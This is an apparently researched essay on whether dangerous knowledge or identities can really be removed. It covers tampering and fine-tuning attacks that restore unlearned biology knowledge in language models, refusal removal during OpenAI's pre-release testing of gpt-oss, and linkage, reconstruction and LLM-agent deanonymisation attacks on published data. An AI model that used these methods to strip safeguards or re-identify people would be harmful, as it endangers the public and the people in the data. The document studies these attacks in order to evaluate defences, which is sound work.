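Unlearning is meant to be a stronger safeguard than refusal because it removes the dangerous knowledge from the model. Most tests of unlearning use WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a proxy for weapons-relevant knowledge without being dangerous itself. Each question has four options, so random guessing yields a score of about 25%.

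In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) applied eight unlearning methods to one model with 8 billion parameters. Its score fell from 70% to between 24% and 32%, depending on the method. They then tried 11 attacks, of which five changed only the prompt and six changed the model's parameters or internal signals. The best prompt attacks raised the scores to between 27% and 39%, so a tester who used only prompts would have concluded that most of the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attacks brought seven of the eight models back to between 57% and 71%.

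The fine-tuning attacks used at most 16 training steps and 128 examples. A single step raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. The only model that resisted the attacks, scoring 36%, was made with TAR, a method designed to resist tampering. However, it had lost much of its ability to write fluently and scored 0.12 on a test of conversation, compared with 0.78 for the original model. TAR's developers, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024), had warned in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* that they concentrated on one family of attacks.

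A higher score after fine-tuning does not by itself prove that the knowledge was still there, since fine-tuning can also teach. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, separated the two by retraining models on some of the removed facts and testing them on others. They gave the original model the same retraining and calculated

recovery rate = (accuracy of the unlearned model) / (accuracy of the original model)

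with both accuracies measured on the facts left out of the retraining. A rate near 1 means that the unlearned model still had nearly everything the original had. For knowledge from the model's initial training, accuracy returned close to its original level, and they concluded that unlearning had hidden most of the information. Making the unlearning more aggressive did not solve the problem, even when it badly damaged the model's other knowledge.

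Earlier experiments with password-locked models showed that a few examples can bring back a capability that researchers had hidden on purpose. The unlearning results are more troubling because unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge.

Unlearning methods also tend to do better in their developers' own tests than in outside ones. Casper and colleagues report that researchers often describe defences that resist thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while outside testers have found that the best defences withstand only several hundred fine-tuning steps. One step usually uses several examples, but that explains only part of the gap.

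Tampering tests can also give some warning of attacks that nobody has invented yet. Che and colleagues compared fine-tuning with prompt attacks on 65 models saved at different stages of unlearning. The better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of them. AISI then ran its own unpublished prompt attacks, which most of the team had not seen, and fine-tuning still did at least as well on 60 of the 65. A developer who keeps a model on its own servers could therefore fine-tune a copy and use the result as a cautious estimate of what later prompts might bring out. The estimate was too low for five models, and all 65 came from the same original, so it supports leaving a safety margin but is not a reliable upper bound.

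### Keeping the knowledge out of training

If unlearning mostly hides knowledge, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data without material related to biological threats. They listed technical terms and flagged every document that contained at least two of them. In the strictest version, they removed all flagged documents, about 8% of the main training data. In a milder version, they used a small classifier to check some of the flagged documents and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

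The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but scored at chance on biology questions that did not let them compare the answer options. The team then fine-tuned them on biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while earlier safeguards added after training had rarely held for more than a few dozen steps. Fine-tuning on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid *circuit breaking*, a competing method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful material.

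Filtering failed when the researchers supplied the missing information. They wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with each question. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. An attacker with a search engine can supply text this way. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the attacker could read the search results without the model, so the model may add little. That is plausible for a question with a one-line answer, but less so for a project that requires combining many papers. Casper and colleagues note that nobody has directly compared models with and without the relevant knowledge on complex, real tasks when both have search tools.

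The evidence also comes from small models that were tested on answering questions rather than carrying out tasks. OpenAI saw no clear benefit from milder filtering in gpt-oss. It had removed hazardous biosecurity material and roughly halved several biology datasets, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, which has similar general ability and whose biology data OpenAI had not cut this way. Filtering may also be hard to apply to hacking, because attack and defence use much of the same knowledge.

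In *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (October 2026), Rosati, Carbo and colleagues challenged the fine-tuning result. A model's parameters can be changed in ways that leave its outputs exactly the same but alter how quickly it learns. They changed the published *Deep Ignorance* models in this way and trained them on biology questions for 293 steps. The filtered model reached 58.5% on the training questions with its original parameters and 69.3% with the changed ones, about the same as the unfiltered model's 68.9%.

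Rosati and colleagues' results support a weaker conclusion than their claim that the tamper resistance was simply an artifact of how the model was written down. On questions not used in training, rewriting the filtered model only narrowed its gap with the unfiltered one, from about 15 points to 6. Each figure is an average of only three runs, and 293 steps is far short of 10,000. The headline comparison is also between a sped-up filtered model and an unfiltered model in its original form, which might pull ahead again if it were sped up too.

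Their more general point, that a model can contain no information about something and still learn it very quickly, is well supported. In one of their examples, the input *X* is either +1 or −1, the right answer is *X*, and a model with a single parameter *a* answers *aX*. At *a* = 0 the model always answers 0, which reveals nothing about the right answer. Its squared error is ½(*a* − 1)², with a slope of −1 at *a* = 0, so one training step of size 1 moves *a* to 1 and makes every answer correct. The claim that a model never learned something can therefore be true on the day of release and still give little protection if an attacker can train the model.

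### Raising the cost of an attack

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computation to find out whether each defence could be broken, and did not try to measure how hard it was. A defence that eventually fails can still be worth having if it makes an attack slow or expensive, as some recent defences measurably do.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes filters that Anthropic developed to block jailbreaks. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the final version over an estimated 1,736 hours. The reported high-risk attack took 30 hours to find, longer than for any other version tested. The filters refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A determined group could easily spend 30 hours looking for an attack, but many casual attackers would give up sooner, and a developer that runs the model on its own servers can respond once it learns of an attack.

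Attacking an open-weight model mainly takes computation and data. The longest fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance* took about 17 hours on two processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that someone who can run 100 fine-tuning steps can easily run thousands more, and they expect good training data to be the real obstacle. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make. But a dataset needs to be made only once, and if it leaks, later attackers can use it for free. Casper and colleagues estimate that thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and they consider it unclear whether getting the data is a serious barrier.

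The gain from filtering depends on how finely developers do it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared the training needed to restore a capability in models with 1.8 billion parameters. Models filtered by removing individual tokens needed 13 times as many training tokens as a model that had undergone unlearning. Removing whole documents, as *Deep Ignorance* did, raised the requirement by only about half. *DETER* (2026) found that suppressing a subject during initial training, on top of filtering, made it even harder to relearn. That study used medical knowledge and models of up to about 1 billion parameters, and warns that the trend may not hold for larger models or hazardous subjects.

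A claim about how many hours or dollars an attack takes is easier to date than a claim that the attack is impossible, because it can be tied to the best attack known at a given time. It also needs revising as attackers get better tools. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that stronger models produce more complex prompt injections, so figures in hours of human work may go out of date quickly.

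### Testing gpt-oss before its release

OpenAI had to make a claim about later attackers when it decided whether to publish gpt-oss in August 2025. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses whether someone could fine-tune the larger model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models could already do in biology. In biology, High means giving novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

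OpenAI attacked its own model as well as testing the version it planned to release. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained one copy to stop refusing requests, and used reinforcement learning to make others as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They gave the biology copy a web browser and specialist datasets to train with, and trained the cybersecurity copy on 264 hacking exercises.

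The biology copy improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It beat o3, which OpenAI had placed below High, by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the rest. The two scored about the same on outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, the extra training made little difference, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Several other elicitation methods added at most four points. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, and OpenAI released it.

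This is a much stronger test than a record of refusals, and Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported one before release. But ranking gpt-oss below o3, and o3 below High, does not show how much improvement would be needed to reach High. The comparison with existing open models found that another model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues caution against relying on this comparison alone, since a series of releases could each add little and together reach a dangerous level.

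They also list methods they did not cover. Their training data was small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. They used simple scaffolds, and did not try dividing a task among several agents or combining gpt-oss with other models. They did not continue the initial training with the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

Better scaffolds may matter most for cybersecurity, where most failures came from general weaknesses in the model's work as an agent. It managed its time badly, struggled with its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. A later scaffold could make up for some of these weaknesses without changing the model. OpenAI estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level exercises. It thought this was feasible for a well-resourced attacker working offline but likely to deter one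 who had to stay hidden on a live system. If a better scaffold cut that number sharply, OpenAI could revise its claim but could not recall the model, which by Casper and colleagues' count was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month.

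## Linkage attacks and how the rules for anonymised data were rewritten

Organisations that publish records about people face the same decision OpenAI faced with gpt-oss. Since the 1990s, outsiders have publicly disproved several claims by health insurers, internet companies and government departments that their data were anonymous. Regulators rewrote their rules in response, and some of the newer rules take into account attacks that do not exist yet.

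### How a linkage attack works

A *linkage attack* identifies people in a release by matching its records with another data source. Suppose a hospital deletes its patients' names and publishes these invented records:

| Record | Birth date | Sex | Postcode | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 March 1961 | F | 40112 | Asthma |
| 2 | 17 June 1974 | M | 40112 | Diabetes |
| 3 | 9 May 2012 | F | 40115 | Epilepsy |

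An attacker then gets hold of the local voter list, which has names but no diagnoses:

| Name | Birth date | Sex | Postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana Reyes | 3 March 1961 | F | 40112 |
| Paul Stone | 17 June 1974 | M | 40112 |
| Peter Lang | 17 June 1974 | M | 40112 |

The attacker looks for voters who have the same birth date, sex and postcode as record 1, finds only Ana Reyes, and concludes that she has asthma. Record 2 matches two men, so the attacker can only guess which one it describes. Record 3 belongs to a child, who is not on the voter list.

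Guidance from HHS, the US Department of Health and Human Services, gives three conditions for such an attack. The record must be distinctive, there must be a source that lists people by name, and the attacker needs a way to match the two. Record 3 is distinctive, but the child is not yet listed by name in any source. She will probably register to vote in 2030, and the attack will then work even though the file has not changed since the hospital published it. Record 2 becomes identifiable as soon as Paul Stone mentions his insulin online.

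The match for record 1 could also be wrong. If another woman with the same birth date lives in the postcode and never registered to vote, the record may be hers. An attacker can be sure of a match only if the outside source is complete or something else confirms it.

### The governor's hospital record

In the 1990s the Group Insurance Commission, which buys health insurance for Massachusetts state employees, released medical data on about 135,000 employees and their relatives. The records had no names but kept each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. *k-anonymity* (Sweeney, 2002) reports that the commission believed the data were anonymous, gave a copy to researchers and sold another to industry.

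Sweeney, then a graduate student, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where Governor William Weld lived. Six people on it shared his birth date. Three of them were men, and of those three, only Weld lived in his ZIP code. Sweeney estimated that birth date, sex and ZIP code were likely to single out 87% of the US population. A later estimate put the share at about 63%.

*The "Re-identification" of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (Barth-Jones, 2012) argues that the voter list alone could not have identified Weld with any certainty. The list had 54,805 names in a city of about 99,000 people, so an unregistered man with the same birthday could have lived in his ZIP code. The 2000 census counted 174 fifty-year-old men there. If birthdays are spread evenly over the year, the chance that none of the other 173 shared Weld's is (364/365)^173, or about 62%. With 150 men, the lowest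 number Barth-Jones considers likely, the chance is 66%.

These figures are probably too low. The list had already ruled out the other registered men, so only unregistered men could have been confused with Weld. Barth-Jones estimates that about 35% of voting-age residents were missing from the list. That leaves roughly 61 men, and the chance that none of them shared Weld's birthday is about 85%.

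Barth-Jones has a stronger argument about what made the match certain. Weld had collapsed at a graduation ceremony in May 1996, and newspapers reported the hospital, the tests and the diagnosis, which anyone could compare with the record. Most patients' hospital stays never reach the news, so the case is a poor guide to their risk of being identified. But it refutes the claim that the data were anonymous, because the newspapers were another outside source that could be linked to the data.

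HHS cited Sweeney's Cambridge study when it drafted its Privacy Rule under HIPAA, the US health insurance law of 1996. The rule took effect in 2003 and gives two ways to remove what links records to people, which is called *de-identifying* data in the US. One, called Safe Harbor, lists 18 kinds of identifier to remove. Data holders may keep only the year of a date and must put all ages of 90 and over into one group. They may keep the first three digits of a ZIP code only if the area those digits cover has more than 20,000 people. Barth-Jones calculates that under Safe Harbor, 7,299 other people would have had the same details as Weld. HHS quotes an estimate that year of birth, sex and three-digit ZIP code single out about 0.04% of US residents.

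### k-anonymity and its successors

Sweeney's own answer was *k-anonymity*. The publisher first lists the *quasi-identifiers*, the fields that an attacker could also find elsewhere, such as birth date and postcode. It then blurs or deletes values until every record has the same quasi-identifiers as at least k − 1 others. If q(r) stands for the quasi-identifiers of record r, the condition is

|{ r′ : q(r′) = q(r) }| ≥ k for every record r.

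An attacker who links on those fields then finds at least k candidates. Sweeney acknowledged that a publisher cannot consider every attack in advance and that the method mainly protects against known ones. The method also assumes that the publisher can tell which fields will appear in other sources, and Sweeney warned that the protection weakens if this judgement is wrong.

Machanavajjhala, Kifer and colleagues showed in *ℓ-Diversity* that an attacker may not need to identify a person's record to learn something private about them. In their example, a hospital publishes a table with k = 4. A woman knows that her 31-year-old neighbour is in it, and all four patients who fit his age and ZIP code have cancer, so she learns his diagnosis without knowing which record is his. Such cases need not be rare. If 60,000 records with three equally common diagnoses are split into groups of five, all five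 patients will share a diagnosis in about one group in 81, which exposes about 740 people.

Their remedy, *ℓ-diversity*, also requires the sensitive values in each group to vary. Other researchers soon found that this was not enough. If 1% of all patients have a disease but half of one group do, the group's diagnoses vary, yet anyone known to be in it appears fifty times as likely to have the disease as patients overall. *On the Complexity of t-Closeness Anonymization and Related Problems* (2013) describes the next definition, *t-closeness*, which limits how far the mix of sensitive values in any group may differ from that in the whole table.

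All three definitions deal with one release at a time. Suppose a patient visits two hospitals and each publishes a protected table. The patient's group has cancer, flu or asthma in the first table and cancer, diabetes or a fracture in the second. Only cancer appears in both, which reveals the diagnosis. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) tested this attack on overlapping parts of two databases and found that ℓ-diversity and t-closeness still allowed considerable breaches. Each new definition had blocked the attack that exposed the previous one, but a publisher who followed the latest could still claim protection only against known attacks.

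### Search logs and film ratings

In August 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by more than 650,000 users, replacing each user's name with a number but leaving the text of the searches unchanged. Within days the *New York Times* had traced user 4417749 to a 62-year-old widow in Lilburn, Georgia, who confirmed that the searches were hers. *A Systematic Review of Re-Identification Attacks on Health Data* (El Emam, Jonker and colleagues, 2011) points out that her searches included her own name and the name of her town.

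iTnews' *AOL user identified from search records* reported that AOL took the data down and apologised. El Emam and colleagues add that AOL dismissed the person responsible, lost its chief technology officer and released no more such data. None of this recovered the copies, and Geist (2006) noted in *Why the AOL Search Fiasco Matters* that the logs were still online for anyone to see.

Two months later, Netflix published about 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers for a $1 million contest to improve its film recommendations. It said on its website that it had removed all identifying information. It added that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves, because Netflix had released only a sample and altered some of the data.

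Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, showed why this was wrong. No single rating identifies anyone, but a combination of several usually does. Suppose an attacker knows m randomly chosen facts about a subscriber, and a wrong record agrees with each of them with probability at most q. Among N records, the expected number of wrong ones that agree with all m facts is at most

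N·q^m.

With N = 480,189, q = 0.1 and m = 8, this is about 0.005, so a record that fits all eight facts is almost certainly the right one. The number of facts needed grows only with the logarithm of N, so a much larger database would add little protection.

The attack also worked when some of the attacker's information was wrong. It scored each record by how well the record matched that information, giving more weight to films that few people had rated, and accepted the best match only if its score was more than 1.5 standard deviations above the second best. When Narayanan and Shmatikov removed the target's record from the data, the attack usually detected that it was missing, so publishing only a sample offered little protection. They also compared the release with the true ratings of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had been altered for one and at most 5 of 229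 for the other.

The attack could single out 99% of records from eight ratings, two of which could be wrong, and their dates to within 14 days. Two ratings and their dates to within three days were enough for 68%. Without dates, it could single out 84% if the attacker knew six of eight films outside the 500 most rated.

The percentages assume that an attacker already has these facts, which the researchers took from the released records themselves. They also ran a much smaller test with a real outside source, comparing the data with public ratings by a few dozen users of the film website IMDb. They found two strong matches, one of them 28 standard deviations ahead of the next candidate, but had no independent way to confirm either. Still, an attacker could learn enough facts by talking about films with a colleague, and a film rating can hint at someone's politics or religion. Netflix cancelled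 a planned second contest in 2010, after a lawsuit and an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission.

The attack was also a problem for k-anonymity. A publisher using k-anonymity has to know which fields an attacker might have, and here any film could be one of them. Blurring them all would have made the data useless for recommending films.

### Pooled DNA and health claims

Researchers had long assumed that averages over many people were safe to publish. Genetic studies, for example, reported how common each DNA variant was among people with a disease, and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) put such figures online. In 2008 Homer and colleagues showed that someone with a person's DNA profile could use these figures to tell whether that person was in the study group. If so, the person probably had the disease.

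For each variant j, let y_j be its frequency in the person's own DNA (0, ½ or 1), P_j its frequency in the general population and M_j its frequency in the study group. The test computes

D_j = |y_j − P_j| − |y_j − M_j|,

which is positive when the person's DNA is closer to the study group than to the population. One person among a thousand shifts each average very slightly, so a single D_j reveals almost nothing. Averaged over hundreds of thousands of variants, the shifts become detectable.

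The NIH moved the pooled data behind an application process that same year. In 2018 it made the pooled data from most studies public again, keeping the restriction for studies it considered sensitive. It had concluded that the risk was small compared with the value to research, especially since an attacker must already have the target's DNA. The attack still worked in 2018, so the reversal reflected a different judgement about how much risk to accept. Consumer DNA tests and genealogy databases have since become more widespread, making the DNA an attacker needs easier to get, which is a reason to revisit that judgement too.

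In August 2016 Australia's Department of Health published decades of medical and prescription claims for about a tenth of the population, with patient and provider numbers encrypted. Researchers at the University of Melbourne worked out how to decrypt the provider numbers, and the department took the data down in September. In December 2017 the same researchers reported that they could also identify patients without breaking any encryption, by matching publicly known facts such as the dates of births and operations. The data had been withdrawn for more than a year by then, but anyone who had kept a copy could still use the second method on it. The government proposed making re-identification of its published data a crime, but parliament never passed the bill.

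### Attacks on data that met the standards

Some of these releases were careless, and defenders of de-identification argue that these cases reveal little about properly prepared data. El Emam and colleagues searched the literature up to October 2010 and found 14 attacks that re-identified real people. On average, the attackers identified 26% of the records, but the 95% confidence interval ran from about 5% to 48%, and many of the studies were small. The review left out genetic data.

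Only two of the 14 attacks were on data de-identified to an existing standard. One, on British census records, produced few confirmed matches. In the other, which HHS commissioned, experts used a commercial database to try to identify about 15,000 patients in Safe Harbor data. They correctly identified two, or 0.013%.

This is good evidence that Safe Harbor greatly reduces the risk from ordinary demographic matching, but weaker evidence about other attacks, because the low rate comes from one set of hospital records and one kind of outside source. El Emam and colleagues also warn that unpublished attacks, both uninteresting failures and deliberately hidden successes, could change their averages. In a *Correction* (2015), they disclosed that they all consult on de-identification and that El Emam founded Privacy Analytics.

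The comparison with "existing standards" is also partly circular. HHS wrote Safe Harbor after the attack on Weld's record, to stop attacks of that kind, so the Massachusetts commission could not have followed it. Counting the commission's data as badly de-identified shows that the current rule would have stopped an old attack, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the rule will stop a new one.

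In *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, Cohen (2022) also attacked a dataset that Harvard and MIT had published, with records of 476,532 students on EdX, their online learning platform. The universities had de-identified the records to comply with the US law on student privacy. Harvard professors with expertise in privacy oversaw the work, chose k = 5 and judged the probability of re-identification to be low.

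The publishers had considered an attacker who knew which courses a student took, and attackers who knew a student's details in any one course, but not someone who knew both kinds of fact across all 16 courses. To such an attacker, 33,925 students (7.1%) had a unique record. Many students had left out their age, sex or education, so some of these records could also fit other people. Allowing for this, 9,125 records could still fit only one student.

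Cohen paid $119.95 for a month's access to a recruiter's search tool on LinkedIn, where people list the courses they have completed. Cohen searched for 135 students and found three matches, and the records showed that each of the three had also failed to finish a course. Cohen was 90% to 95% confident in the matches but could not confirm them, because an ethics board had forbidden contact with the students. Harvard and MIT promptly replaced the data with a heavily redacted version.

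The attack identified only three students, but it is a counterexample to the claim that nobody had broken a release that experts had prepared to a legal standard. It does not show that k-anonymous data are generally easy to break. The publishers had tried to protect the data against each of their imagined attackers separately, but the real attacker combined what those attackers were assumed to know. The protection against one imagined attacker, who knew only which courses each student took, also failed for 245 students. Their combinations of courses were unique, probably because the publishers had deleted some records after making the data 5-anonymous against that attacker.

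Cohen also proved that some k-anonymous data leak information without an outside source. Suppose the software hides a value only when it has to, and it has hidden whether each of two otherwise matching people is rich. One must be rich and the other not, because the software would have had no reason to hide two identical answers. The general proof relies on specially constructed data, and Cohen did not test the result on existing anonymisation software.

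Researchers have continued to attack health data too. *Risks to Patient Privacy* reports that patients were re-identified in statewide hospital data from Maine and Vermont, and notes that most states follow some version of Safe Harbor before sharing such records.

### Rules that allow for later attacks

Safe Harbor is mostly a fixed list, so a publisher can follow it without forecasting anything, but it can't use Safe Harbor if it actually knows that the remaining data could identify someone. The Privacy Rule's other method, *expert determination*, depends more on the circumstances. A qualified person must find a "very small" risk that an anticipated recipient could identify someone from the data, alone or combined with other reasonably available information, and must document the methods and results.

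HHS sets no number for a "very small" risk, because the same data can be safe in one setting and risky in another. The risk can depend on the price of a voter list. According to HHS, the list was free in North Carolina but cost more than $15,000 in Wisconsin, so an expert might consider the same data riskier in North Carolina. A change in a state's fees could therefore change the expert's assessment, even if no new technique had appeared.

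The rule does not require an expert's determination to have an end date, but HHS reports that some experts set one. In a *time-limited certification*, the expert forecasts how computing power and access to other data will change, then sets a period during which the data should remain reasonably protected. For example, a hospital might send a research company new records every month under a two-year certificate. When it expires, an expert has to examine whether future files need more blurring or a different method.

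HHS states that data already sent may still be adequately protected after the period ends. The expert's forecast has expired, and nobody has yet made a new one. This is a sensible way to treat an expired claim, but the certificate works best when there will be another release to stop or change. It helps much less with a file that a publisher releases only once, because de-identified data are no longer subject to the Privacy Rule, so the rule gives the publisher no power to restrict copies after the end date.

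Under European law, anonymous data can become personal again once identification becomes easy enough, even if the file is unchanged. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies only to information about people who can be identified. Under its preamble, organisations must consider all the means "reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by themselves or by another person, taking into account the cost and time required, the technology available at the time of processing, and technological developments. Cohen notes that this test leaves out attacks that are possible but unlikely, so it covers less than a cryptographer would want.

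In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation techniques, written under the law that preceded the GDPR, the EU's data protection authorities advised organisations to reassess the risks regularly rather than treat anonymisation as a one-off exercise. The authorities also asked whether an outsider could single out a person, link two records about the same person, or infer something about them. These questions cover more than names, and the last would cover a neighbour who learns a diagnosis without finding the right record.

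Whether data are personal can also depend on who holds them, as the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* in September 2025. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from people affected by the collapse of a Spanish bank. It replaced their names with codes, kept the key, and passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The court held that coded data are not automatically personal data for every recipient, since a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying anyone. But the board could identify the commenters, so its duty to tell them who would receive their data had to be judged from its own position when it collected the comments. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data to apply a similar test to each holder separately.

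The ruling fits the general form of an absence claim, which has to name the actor as well as the data or model. It also means the claim can go out of date more easily, because a conclusion that was right about a recipient may no longer hold if that recipient acquires another database or passes the file on.

The UK's Information Commissioner's Office gives publishers a more concrete attacker to consider. Its *motivated-intruder test* is whether someone who has no prior knowledge of the people in the data, but wants to identify one of them, would succeed. The intruder is reasonably competent, can use the internet, libraries and public records, and may question people who know more. The test does not assume hacking skills, specialist equipment or a willingness to break the law. A publisher can run it by asking someone to try. Like Redwood Research's hired red team, that person stands in for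 a particular class of attacker, and the result has to be updated as that class gets better tools.

### Language models as intruders

Language models now let an ordinary intruder do much of what used to require a skilled investigator. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent full internet access and had it identify users of the technology forum Hacker News from their pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The agent did so with high precision, matching work that would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

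They also built a cheaper attack for linking two large collections of text about pseudonymous people. A model first extracts identifying details, such as a job or a home town. A search over numerical representations of meaning then finds likely matches in the other collection. Finally, a model compares the best candidates and rejects false matches. Unlike the Netflix attack, which needed structured ratings and dates, this one works directly on what people write, on any platform.

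Such an attack can quickly follow a data release. In December 2025, Anthropic published transcripts of interviews with professionals about their use of AI. By January 2026, *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (2026) had reported the re-identification of participants, and Lermen and colleagues also reported it in February. Researchers have since begun working on defences, as in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (2026), while *AgentDoxx* (2026) studies agents that use web search to identify people in anonymised text.

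These attacks weaken one of the better arguments for older releases. In 2012 Barth-Jones could reasonably object that checking every man of about fifty in a ZIP code would be too tedious for a lone attacker. An agent can now do that checking for thousands of records. The objection about incomplete sources holds up better, since an agent cannot rule out a person who has left no trace online. Lermen and colleagues conclude that the "practical obscurity" protecting pseudonymous users no longer holds. An expert who certified a set of interview transcripts in 2020 because nobody would read them all closely would have to reconsider, even if the transcripts had not changed.

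### Access without publication

A publisher that cannot predict later attacks can keep control of the data instead. Many now offer *tiered access*: anyone can download coarse tables, approved researchers can apply for more detail, and the most sensitive records stay on the publisher's own system. The NIH did this when it put its pooled genetic data behind an application process.

The most restrictive tier is often a *secure data environment*, in which researchers analyse records but cannot bring in another dataset that contains names. This removes the second condition for linkage, a source to match against. *What is the patient re-identification risk from using de-identified clinical free text*, a review of medical notes, found no further re-identification methods in the academic literature for settings that carefully prevent linkage and limit access to legitimate researchers. This finding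 covers only known attacks, and a researcher might still recognise a patient from memory. But if someone finds a new attack, the publisher can close the environment or change what it shows.

Controlled access therefore makes an end date enforceable in practice, as it does for a model that stays on the developer's servers. However, it also means that fewer people can use the data or test the protection, and outsiders found several of the failures described here only because they had copies to attack.

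## Reconstruction attacks and the change of method at the US Census Bureau

The US Census Bureau has to publish detailed census figures rather than keep them in a secure data environment, because states need them to draw voting districts. But a federal law, Title 13, forbids it to reveal anyone's answers. To protect those answers, it relied heavily for decades on publishing totals instead of individual records, and it released more than 150 billion totals after the 2010 Census. It later ran a reconstruction attack on those totals, found that it could recover individual records, and changed its method for the 2020 Census.

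### Why totals seemed safe

A linkage attack works by matching individual records, which a table of totals does not contain. Like the geneticists who published pooled DNA figures, agencies assumed that combining people's data removed the detail that could identify them, so they set looser rules for tables than for individual records.

The Bureau applied much stricter rules to individual records from the 2010 Census than to tables, as Abowd, Adams and colleagues explain in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). Before releasing either, it exchanged the locations of some households, a method called *swapping*. The swapped file had one record for each of 308,745,538 people, and the Bureau considered it too revealing to publish. When it released individual records from the file, it gave only a 10% sample and identified no area with fewer than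 100,000 people. But it also published tables computed from the same file, without further protection, down to the census block, the smallest area it uses. About 6.2 million blocks were inhabited, some by only one person.

Agencies knew that figures based on very few people could reveal personal information. If two people live on a block and a table gives their average age, each can work out the other's. Agencies therefore often withheld such figures, along with some others that would let a reader recover the missing ones by subtraction. Checking every combination of tables for this problem quickly becomes impractical, so the claim that the tables were safe rested largely on nobody having combined enough of them.

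### How many accurate totals are too many

In 2003 the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that a publisher cannot give accurate answers to too many questions about the same people without revealing their data. Suppose each of *n* people has a secret answer *x*ᵢ, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. An attacker names a group *S* and asks how many of its members answered yes. The agency replies with a number *a*(*S*) that may be wrong by up to *E*:

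|*a*(*S*) − Σ_{i∈S} *x*ᵢ| ≤ *E*

If *E* is well below √*n* (formally, if *E*/√*n* shrinks to zero as *n* grows), the attacker needs to ask about only roughly *n*(log *n*)² random groups. A feasible amount of computation will then almost certainly produce a list of answers that is right for nearly everyone, with the share of wrong entries shrinking to zero as *n* grows.

The simplest case to follow is an attacker who asks about every possible group and then looks for any list *y* that fits all the replies to within *E*. For the group of people who have a 1 in *y* when the truth is 0, the true total is 0, so the agency's reply is at most *E*. The total according to *y* is the size of the group, and it can exceed the reply by at most *E*, so the group has at most 2*E* members. By the same argument, at most 2*E* people have a 0 in *y* when the truth is 1, so *y* is wrong about at most 4*E* people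 in all.

Asking about every group would take 2ⁿ questions. Asking about random groups takes far fewer, because if a list *y* is wrong about a fixed share of people, its total for a random group will typically differ from the true total by on the order of √*n*. If the errors in the answers are well below √*n*, they are too small to hide this difference, and after enough questions only nearly correct lists still fit the answers.

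The theorem does not apply if an agency allows larger errors or answers fewer questions. For a million people, √*n* is 1,000, an error that would hardly matter in a total of 500,000. For a block of 50 people, it is about 7, which would make many of the block's figures useless. The theorem is about large *n*, so the figure for the block is only a rough guide, but it shows why the later dispute was mostly about small places.

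The theorem assumes that the attacker can ask about random groups, but the Bureau chooses which groups to count, so the theorem did not prove that census tables were unsafe. Someone had to attempt a reconstruction to find out whether the Bureau's choices revealed too much.

### A reconstruction by hand

A *reconstruction attack* works back from published statistics to the records behind them. Suppose an agency publishes these invented figures for a block and withholds anything based on fewer than three people:

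| Group | Number | Median age | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5 | 36 | 42 |
| Women and girls | 3 | 34 | 36 |
| Men and boys | withheld | withheld | withheld |
| Married | 4 | 50.5 | 50.25 |
| Unmarried | withheld | withheld | withheld |

The five ages add up to 5 × 42 = 210. The ages of the four married people add up to 4 × 50.25 = 201, so the unmarried person is 9. The ages of the women and girls add up to 108, which leaves 102 for the two men or boys.

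If the child were a boy, the other male would be 93. One female is 34, the median for her group, and another is 34 or younger. With the boy, three people would be 34 or younger, so the median for the whole block could not be 36. The child is therefore a girl, and the other two females are 34 and 108 − 9 − 34 = 65.

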